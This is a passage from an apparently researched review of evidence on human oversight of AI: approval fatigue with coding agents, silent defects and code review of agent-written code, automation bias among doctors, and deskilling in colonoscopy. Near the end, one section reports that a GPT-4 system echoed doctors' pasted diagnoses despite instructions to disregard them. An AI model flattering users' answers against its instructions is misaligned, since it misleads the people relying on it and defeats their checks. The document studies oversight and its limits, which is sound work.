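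The fall from 17% to 5% is the most direct evidence yet that people become less vigilant as they approve more requests. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the planted command at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have worked quickly and read little from the start. Randomly assigning the position before the session would have mostly solved this problem, and planting two commands in each session would have shown whether the same person got worse.

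Even taken at face value, fatigue within the session explains few of the misses. If every tester had done as well as those who met the command early, they would have caught about 180 of the 1,053 commands instead of 143, and about 870 would still have got through. The testers may have already been in the habit of clicking through prompts in their ordinary work, or they may never have seen much reason to read them. A rest break would help with the decline during a session, but it would not prevent most of the misses.

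### Approving less and interrupting more

A user who stops approving each action may still be watching. Anthropic had argued for this more hopeful view six months earlier, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concluded that as people gain experience, they move from approving every step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

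Some of the rise in interruptions would happen even if nobody watched more closely. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, but once approval is automatic, the only way to stop it is to interrupt. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. These experienced users are also an unusual group. The study covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and was published the following February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the tool, or had a bad accident with it, may have left before reaching that point.

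Anthropic used its own model to sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons. Most of these interruptions seem intended to steer the work, which takes a different kind of attention from watching for a rare and serious error.

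Monitoring also suits some errors better than others. Someone watching an agent take the wrong approach to a problem has time to stop it, but a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone can intervene. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public API were irreversible, so monitoring could work well for nearly all actions and still fail on the few that could do the most harm. Monitoring also gets harder as agents work for longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes by January 2026. That is longer than people in the old vigilance experiments could stay attentive.

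Experienced users probably still pay attention to what their agents do, since they interrupt more often. But the February study did not count the harmful actions they missed, so it cannot show whether they catch more or fewer. To find out, someone would have to plant the same dangerous commands for users who approve actions by hand and users who only monitor. Fewer interventions can also be a good sign. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

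Developers seem aware of what monitoring requires. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, developers asked in more than half of the responses for limits on what the agent can do, a clear view of its actions, or a way to undo them.

### Silent defects in finished code

Reviewers have more time to read finished code than to approve a command, but their catch rates are low. In the laboratory study by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects they encountered, or 39%.

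Each participant did six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another, and code with a visible failure for the third. The silent defects passed the automated checks, while the visible failures failed them and came with a comment explaining the problem. Everyone knew from the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing guaranteed nothing more.

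One task was to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds. The agent's code ignored the refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal the error. But a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a balance equal to the full charge instead of zero.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant checked the code beyond the compulsory test. In 23 cases, they made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40, they tested something specific to the task, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the defect. Of those 35 cases, the participant missed what the evidence meant in five, and recognised the defect but failed to fix it in four. The remaining 26 were successes, and two more cases succeeded by other routes.

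Complacency, in the sense of checking too little, explains only part of this. Many participants put in effort but chose a check that could not have found the error. That is closer to a lack of skill, which fits the study's finding that advanced programmers did much better than beginners. Participants spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they fixed the defect as on tasks where they didn't (10.8 minutes against 5.8), but some of the extra time must have gone into the fixing.

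Participants were usually confident even when they had missed the defect, and seeing their results after the first round barely changed their confidence. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful. Sixteen people caught one silent defect but missed the other. On average, they rated their checking almost one point higher, out of five, on the task where they caught the defect. An employer might learn something by asking overseers whether they checked a piece of work more closely than usual.

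When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When a correct task came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11 (9%). Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, and it needs repeating with many more people, because the 11 cases came from just six participants. A failure may make people more careful until the next success, but that would not explain why the rate fell as low as 9%. Participants who had not yet seen a visible failure in that round fixed about two in five silent defects, so the rate should have returned to about that level if the effect of the failure had merely worn off. The share of defects fixed also varied widely by task, from 8% to 75%, though the difference between the 50% and 9% rates remained after an adjustment for this.

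This finding would matter a lot if it held up, because an overseer with a good agent nearly always sees correct work just before the rare mistake. However, the tasks were brief exercises, and one participant admitted to trying less hard because little was at stake. Participants also worked alone, whereas many software teams have a second person read code before it goes into use.

### Code review in working teams

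A programmer who wants to change a shared codebase usually opens a pull request, which shows the proposed changes and invites comments. A reviewer can ask for corrections or approve the request, and after approval someone merges the changes into the code. Agents now open pull requests too. Public projects keep a record of this process, and researchers have analysed hundreds of thousands of such requests.

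Most of these counts depend heavily on the number, size and quality of the code changes submitted. A team's norms have changed only if it treats similar work differently from before, for example by no longer expecting a second person to read it.

Merge rates are weak evidence of reviewers' standards. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), projects merged 71.5% of 33,596 pull requests from agents. But the rate was 82.6% for OpenAI's Codex and 43.0% for GitHub's Copilot, and the median time to a decision was under an hour for Codex and 13 hours for Copilot. Differences in the code, or in what people use each agent for, could easily produce gaps that large even if reviewers applied the same standards to both.

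Comment counts are no better as a measure, because more comments could mean either closer reading or worse code. The studies also disagree about whether agents' code draws more discussion. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than human ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. But in the sample used in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), half of agents' pull requests received no comments, compared with 38% of human ones.

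The best evidence of declining attention comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which tracked the same 400 reviewers over seven months of 2025. Each had reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents in that time. The share of these reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% from the reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not just become more lenient in general.

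Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust good code would have kept inspecting it as closely. But comments record only the problems reviewers chose to raise, not how closely they read the code. If the agents improved, attentive reviewers would have had less to comment on. They would also have needed fewer rounds before approving each change, which by itself would raise the share of reviews that end in approval. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of the agents' quality, so they cannot rule this out. It is therefore unclear whether the change in reviewers' behaviour reflects lower standards.

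Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite trend. They tracked pull requests in 2,860 public projects up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent-written changes had no record of human review. By February this had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for human-written changes. The share of unreviewed changes is closer to a measure of a norm, because it concerns whether anyone reviews the code at all. Projects also seemed to choose which changes to leave unreviewed. Among projects that merged some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with only 25% of their bug fixes.

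The two findings can both be true. Yu and colleagues measured how regular reviewers behaved in the first half of 2025, and Agarwal and colleagues measured how many changes got any review, mostly later. A project might start requiring review of every agent-written change while its most experienced reviewers check each one less carefully. The rise in coverage counts against the idea that review practices never recover once they slip.

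Who does the looking has also changed. Averaging across projects for the whole period, Agarwal and colleagues found:

| Who reviewed the merged change | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| No human | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The share of agent-written changes that had independent review depends on whether the agent counts as the author or as a tool. If it counts as the author, the person who ran it is an independent reviewer, and the share is 65.5%, compared with 48.0% for human-written changes. If it counts as a tool, that person is reviewing their own work, and the share drops to 25.4%.

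The results of another comparison depend heavily on which projects are included. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review. In projects that also had human-written pull requests in the sample, the figure was 29% for agents' pull requests and 35% for human-written ones. When the paper's categories are added up, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones.

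About a quarter of those people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% of human comments on human work. It is hard to tell whether this change in practice is for the worse, since an overseer who tells an agent to fix something has at least noticed it. The records also omit anyone who read a change carefully and merged it without writing anything down, and they don't always show which changes are an agent's. For *Who Approved This?* (2026), researchers at a financial technology startup asked its engineers whether they could tell when an agent had prepared a pull request that came from a colleague's account.

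Private companies may differ from public projects. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software firm whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. The firm met the target in ten months, and each reviewer's load also doubled. Within months, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

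The doubled load comes entirely from a higher volume of changes. The shift from human to automated review is a change in norms, or at least in what the firm tolerated. But the share of changes that engineers later had to undo stayed flat, as did later fixes. Less human checking doesn't necessarily let more errors through if the code is better or automated reviewers make up the difference, and either or both may have happened here. With twice as many changes, though, a flat rate still means roughly twice as many failures for the firm's customers. Engineers can also only undo the mistakes they notice, so the count may leave out undetected defects.

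Studies of public code give a similarly mixed picture of what happens after merging. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 37,623 pull requests by agents, mostly from the first half of 2025, with human-written ones. The odds that agents' code contained a pattern associated with security weaknesses were about a third lower. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) summarises work by Rahman and Shihab, who found that people changed agents' code less often than human code after merging, but that more of those changes, proportionally, corrected faults. It also reports that 22.7% of the agent-introduced problems detected by automated code analysis remained in the latest version of the projects. None of these figures isolates the effect of human review, because the quality of merged code depends on the author as well as the reviewer.

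### Who owns agent-written code

Whether independent review has become rarer therefore depends on whom a team regards as the author. Open-source projects with written policies have mostly put the responsibility on people. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that these policies generally allow AI assistance but require contributors to disclose it, stay involved and answer for the result, much as the Linux kernel's rules do. Projects that adopted such policies also had more disclosure and more extensive discussion in review. This is one of the few findings directly about norms, but projects that write rules may already have been stricter.

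The rules rest on an old management principle. The software engineering professor Diomidis Spinellis (2026), in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, argues that managers who delegate a task remain accountable for it, and that the same should hold when they delegate to an agent. Practitioners surveyed in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) seem to agree. They expected people to keep reviewing AI-generated code, and some gave legal reasons. But they also foresaw having to "review the AI review", which makes it less clear whose judgement a final approval represents.

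People can accept responsibility for code without feeling that it is theirs. *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (2026) describes an experiment by Seo, Deldari and Mentis with 30 participants. The more the AI contributed, the less they felt the code was theirs, but their willingness to answer for it in real use stayed fairly stable. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who fears that people will stop taking responsibility for code they didn't write, although it is easy to say one will answer for code before it has failed.

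Someone can also accept responsibility for code without having read it. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) reports on 33 students who built software with AI agents. Half of them read 30% or less of the generated code before committing it, and one blamed the deadline and the quantity of code. Seventeen of the 33 felt responsible for the code's defects, but six of those 17 could not have changed the code without the agent's help. Those six would have satisfied a rule that requires only a person willing to take responsibility, but not the rule Steve Rostedt proposed for the Linux kernel, which requires whoever signs to understand the code and be able to fix it. The proportions may not carry over to working teams, because students have less experience than professionals and less to lose.

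## Automation bias in medicine: accepting a wrong answer from an AI

Bad advice from an AI system is harder to catch in medicine than in programming. A radiologist who doubts the system's reading of a mammogram may not learn for months who was right, while a programmer who doubts a piece of code can run it. Medicine also has more experiments on the subject than other fields. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials in which people received help from an algorithm, and 149 of them were medical.

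### Errors of commission and omission

Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission (following wrong advice) and errors of omission (missing what the system did not flag). A doctor makes an error of commission by prescribing a blood thinner because a machine has misread a patient's electrocardiogram as showing atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted such misreadings in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases ended in unnecessary drugs. If prescribing software gives no warning about two drugs that are dangerous together, a doctor who relies on it and prescribes both makes an error of omission.

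Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, produced both kinds of error in one experiment. They asked 120 medical students in their last two years to prescribe for nine imaginary patients. Each patient's list included one drug unsafe for that patient. The software gave no alerts for three patients and correctly warned about the unsafe drug for another three. For the other three, it missed the unsafe drug and warned against a safe one.

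| Alerts | Missed the unsafe drug (omission) | Withheld a safe drug (commission) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The students knew that the alerts were occasionally wrong, and they had instructions to check every time against a drug reference built into the software. Interruptions and longer drug lists made no detectable difference, which does not fit well with the idea that people make these errors mainly when other tasks compete for their attention.

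The software could still have been worth having. If the students had kept responding the same way, alerts that were right for 41% of patients would have prevented as many omissions as they caused. If both kinds of error count equally, the alerts would have had to be right for about two-thirds of patients to prevent as many errors as they caused.

### Wrong ratings on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

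| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct over all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column averages the other two, weighted by the number of right and wrong suggestions. Since 70% of the suggestions were right, the two less experienced groups would have scored higher by copying them all. They followed many of the wrong suggestions and also rejected some of the right ones.

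The readers never worked without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from wrong advice doing harm and how much from right advice helping. Sánchez's review of the field, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), adds that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The high error rate would exaggerate how often doctors are misled in practice. But it also gave the readers many chances to notice that the advice was unreliable, so a system that erred once in a hundred cases might mislead them more easily each time it did.

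Experience offered more protection in two later experiments. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of breast images and an AI's estimate of the cancer risk. Early-stage residents chose the correct next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. Advanced residents' accuracy hardly changed (90.7% and 89.3%).

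In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans, some of which an AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of those scans as unremarkable without the AI's marks but 23.3% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable with or without the marks.

Both experiments were small, and the errors in the aneurysm study were all false alarms. Experience may help less when the system misses something. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial system that marks suspicious areas.

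For the 14 cancers that the system had failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. But on 14 mammograms without cancer that the system had wrongly marked, the readers did better with the AI, correctly clearing 39% compared with 21% without it. The researchers therefore advise vendors to concentrate on reducing missed cancers, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

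On images with cancers that the system had missed, the readers' eyes settled on slightly fewer points per second than without the AI (0.44 against 0.47). That difference seems too small to explain the loss of almost half their detections. They may have looked at some tumours and judged them harmless because the system had not marked them. But the figures are averages over the whole image, so they don't rule out that the readers skipped the areas containing tumours.

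### Flawed advice from language models

A language model can give a doctor a diagnosis with fluent reasons, which may be harder to dismiss than a mark on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors in the trial had received 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate an AI's output critically. They worked through six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. According to the trial's registration on MedPath, the errors were subtle, but trained doctors should be able to identify them.

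Doctors with the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set.

These averages cover all six cases, so the effect where the advice was wrong was probably larger. If the three flawed recommendations caused the whole difference, they lowered doctors' scores on those cases by about 28 points. The effect on doctors who read the advice could be even larger, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. But the trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that half-wrong advice is worse than no advice. As Sánchez points out, it also had no untrained group, so the training may have helped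 a good deal or not at all.

A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), added a warning. It gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light, which the researchers derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

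Doctors can evidently do better with flawed advice when a signal marks which parts to doubt. But the traffic light was also advice from AI, so the doctors may have been no more vigilant than before and may simply have followed a second system that was right more often.

Doctors also follow bad advice from people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice, telling some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a human expert. The advice reduced accuracy to a similar extent in both groups. So some of what researchers call automation bias may be ordinary deference to a source that seems competent.

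### Right advice rejected, wrong advice accepted

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both how doctors responded to wrong advice from a language model and how much right advice helped them. They asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 questions each. After each answer, the doctor saw the model's answer and the sources it cited, and could change their own. The errors were the model's own, which makes them more realistic than planted ones.

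The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers and changed 23 of their 521 right answers to wrong ones.

When a doctor was right and the model wrong, the doctor gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases. When a doctor was wrong and the model right, the doctor failed to take the correct advice in 61 of 171 cases. The two error rates were about the same, but rejecting correct advice led to more than three times as many wrong answers as accepting wrong advice, because the model was right in most of these disagreements.

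In Chanda and colleagues' comparison, doctors who thought that at least one cited source supported the model's wrong answer kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases (35%), while those who saw no support kept it in 23 of 25 (92%). Employers might expect citations to make an AI's work easier to check, but here they may have made wrong answers more convincing. The comparison can't establish that the citations changed the doctors' minds, because the doctors judged for themselves whether a source supported the answer, and those already inclined to agree with the model may have read its sources more generously.

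### Susceptibility at one moment

These experiments show how doctors respond to wrong advice over one or two sittings, but testing the erosion argument requires evidence of change over time. Only 51 of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed dealt with the effects of repeated exposure.

They suggest measuring several effects separately. Suppose that, six months into a trial, radiologists who have never had AI get 70% of cases right. Others, who are receiving it for the first time that month, get 80% right, and those who have had it all along get 76%. Then:

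- the immediate effect of the AI is 80 − 70 = +10 points;
- the habituation effect, due to having used it before, is 76 − 80 = −4 points;
- the global effect, the total of the two, is 76 − 70 = +6 points.

A trial that compared only doctors who always use the AI with doctors who never use it would find the six-point benefit, but it could not show that the benefit would have been ten points without the habituation. Wang and Baiocchi therefore propose randomly assigning when each doctor starts and stops using the AI. This design would also show whether doctors who stop have lost any unaided skill, which researchers have begun to study in colonoscopy.

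Many trials instead show each doctor the AI's advice on some cases and hide it on others. If using the AI changes how a doctor works without it, this method mismeasures the AI's effect, because the cases without advice no longer show how the doctor would have worked if they had never used AI.

Automation bias does not necessarily grow with exposure to an algorithm. Wang and Baiocchi cite experiments in which people who saw an algorithm make early mistakes relied on it too little afterwards. They also describe a field trial in which a judge decided whether to release defendants before trial, with an algorithm's help in some cases. The study found no sign that earlier decisions with the algorithm affected later ones, although the test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

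*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* describes research that related people's use of AI in diagnosis to their critical thinking over time. The research relied on self-reports, which may reveal little about errors, as the programmers who felt confident after missing a defect show. Radiologists Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess responded to the eye-tracking results by calling for studies of how doctors' use of AI changes after hospitals adopt it, according to AuntMinnie.

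### The MASAI screening trial

The largest body of evidence on patients comes from MASAI, a trial in Sweden's breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. Two radiologists normally read each Swedish mammogram. In the AI group, the system scored each examination for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

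*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the trial's final results in January 2026. The results include interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The table also includes detection rates from an earlier report of the trial, as Sánchez gives them.

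| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group also had 44% less reading to do. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The plausible range runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. This met the trial's goal of showing that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure.

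Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. Some of the extra cancers may have been overdiagnosed. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told The ASCO Post that studies of future screening rounds would help show the long-term benefits and risks.

The results also give weak evidence about whether radiologists became complacent over time. Among the first 80,033 women, AI-supported reading found 1.2 times as many cancers as standard reading. Among all 105,934, it found 1.29 times as many, so its advantage must have been larger among the women who were added later. Growing complacency would tend to shrink that advantage. The difference between the earlier and later women may be due to chance, and the trial was not designed to track individual radiologists. But if their vigilance did decline over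 those 20 months, it didn't decline enough to cancel the benefit.

### How a biased reader can find more cancer

Wrong or missing AI advice can make a radiologist worse at reading some mammograms, while correct advice makes them better at reading many more. Suppose 100 women have breast cancer, and an AI marks 90 of the cancers and misses ten. Suppose also that the marks raise the radiologist's detection rate for those 90 from 74% to 84%, while the rate for the ten unmarked cancers falls from 71% to 39%, the same drop as in Taib and colleagues' experiment.

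| | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 90 cancers that the AI marks | 66.6 | 75.6 |
| 10 cancers that the AI misses | 7.1 | 3.9 |
| All 100 | 73.7 | 79.5 |

In this example, the radiologist's catch rate for the AI's errors falls by almost half, but the radiologist finds about six more cancers in every hundred. The totals are close to the sensitivities in MASAI only because of the numbers chosen here. With the same changes in detection, the AI would do net harm if it missed more than about 24% of cancers. The AI in the eye-tracking experiment missed 14 of 40 (35%) because the researchers deliberately chose a set full of its errors.

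Another eye-tracking study suggests why the gain and the loss might occur together. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 screening radiologists read mammograms with and without AI. With AI, they spent more time looking at the areas it had marked and less time on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. This should help them detect a cancer that the AI has marked but make them more likely to miss one elsewhere.

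MASAI could not measure this bias because it compared two entire ways of screening, and the AI changed how many radiologists read each mammogram as well as what they saw. Some women in the AI group may have had cancers that an unaided radiologist would have found. However, the evidence from breast screening in Sweden is against the second premise of the erosion argument, that lost checking outweighs the accuracy gained. The bias matters even if women benefit on average, because a radiologist who used the AI's marks and still searched the rest of the image would find more cancers than either group did.

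### Doctor first or AI first

Asking doctors to reach their own conclusion before they see the AI's seems an obvious way to keep their judgement independent. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the order matters. Seventy American doctors worked through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to compare its reasoning with the doctor's. One group saw the AI's analysis first, while the other answered first, using ordinary reference works, and could then revise their answers.

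| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |

The results for doctors without AI come from the doctor-first group before they saw the AI's analysis. The three-point difference between the two orders could be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the decisions that matter most to a patient, the final diagnosis and the next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

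Doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis could still be misled by it. Their scores on those decisions rose in 52 cases after they saw the analysis but fell in 12. The dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study also committed to an answer first, and they still gave up a right answer in about a third of the cases where the model was wrong.

Part of the problem with the doctor-first order was that the AI tended to agree with the answers doctors pasted into it, which made it less likely to correct their mistakes. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of possible diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% of doctor-first cases, compared with 3% of AI-first cases. This happened even though its instructions were to disregard the doctor's answers.

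These results come from a system that scored 87% alone, well above the unaided doctors. When the AI usually diagnoses better than the doctor, a doctor who is strongly influenced by it will usually benefit. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the AI's advice, so their trial can't show which order helps doctors catch wrong answers. If seeing the AI's answer first makes it more persuasive, as they suspect, that order could be better on average but worse when the AI is wrong. A doctor could avoid influence in either direction by writing down an answer before seeing the AI's and not showing it to the AI until the AI had given its own.

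## Deskilling: what professionals lose when an AI does part of the work

A doctor who accepts an AI's wrong answer may still be able to find the right one without the AI. The third premise of the erosion argument is that this ability fades because the AI now does the work that kept the doctor in practice. Researchers have found that doctors, students and pilots did worse without a machine after working with one, but that alone doesn't show that anyone lost a skill.

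### Four reasons for worse unaided work

*AI as Teammate* (2026) defines deskilling as the atrophy of a skill that a person once had, after sustained reliance on AI. Three other things can look the same from outside. Suppose an endoscopist, a doctor who inspects the bowel with a camera, uses software that marks possible growths and then does badly on a day when it is off. There are four possible explanations:

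- **Deskilling.** The endoscopist used to recognise flat, pale growths and no longer can, however hard they look.
- **A skill never acquired.** The endoscopist trained with the software and never learned to recognise such growths.
- **Reduced effort.** The endoscopist can still recognise them but has got used to searching less thoroughly.
- **A shift to other skills.** The endoscopist has chosen to leave spotting growths to the software and has become better at something else, such as exposing more of the bowel wall to the camera.

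Effort can drop quickly. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes randomised experiments in which 1,222 people did arithmetic or reading exercises, some with an AI's help. After losing access to the AI, the helped group did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. People don't forget arithmetic in one sitting, so most of this difference must come from reduced effort. Fan (2026) writes in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that the harm was concentrated among those who had asked the AI for solutions rather than hints.

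One experiment could separate all four explanations. An employer would give the AI to randomly chosen staff first and to the rest later. Everyone would take tests on cases with known answers, without AI, before it arrived and every few months afterwards. In each test, the employer would offer some people a bonus for accuracy. The random order would rule out changes in workload as the cause of any decline, the standard cases would rule out changes in patients, and the bonus would show how much of the decline came from reduced effort.

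| Explanation | Score before AI | Score after months with AI | Score with a bonus | Other skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | Good | Worse | Still worse | No better |
| Skill never acquired | Poor | Poor | Poor | No better |
| Reduced effort | Good | Worse | Good again | No better |
| Shift to other skills | Good | Worse | Still worse | Better |

A professional who shifts to other skills still loses an old one, but gains something in exchange that may or may not be worth the loss.

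The economist Li Gan and the AI safety researcher Eric Gan reviewed the evidence from medicine and aviation in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) and found nothing that isolates the effect of lost practice. They propose a long-term study that would link records of people's work to repeated tests of their skills.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland, which introduced AI software for detecting growths in November and December 2021. As part of a trial, the software switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors used it on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the examinations these doctors did without AI before and after its introduction.

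The 19 endoscopists averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one cancer or adenoma (a growth that can become cancer). In the three months before the centres began using AI, the doctors found a cancer or adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 examinations, they did so in 145 of 648 unaided examinations (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds ratio was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89), where 1 means no change.

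A commentary on the study called it "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling", according to The ASCO Post. But the study compared two periods that differed in more than the software. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the extra patients may have had fewer adenomas.

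Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera back out, so nobody can check whether the doctors hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important gap because withdrawal time can strongly affect detection. She also thinks the adjustments probably did not remove all the differences between the two groups of patients. The known differences would tend to have opposite effects, since the later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but was slightly younger, and younger people tend to have fewer.

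The fall was also very uneven. These are the unaided detection rates for each centre, with the later figures worked out from the published totals:

| Centre | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) |
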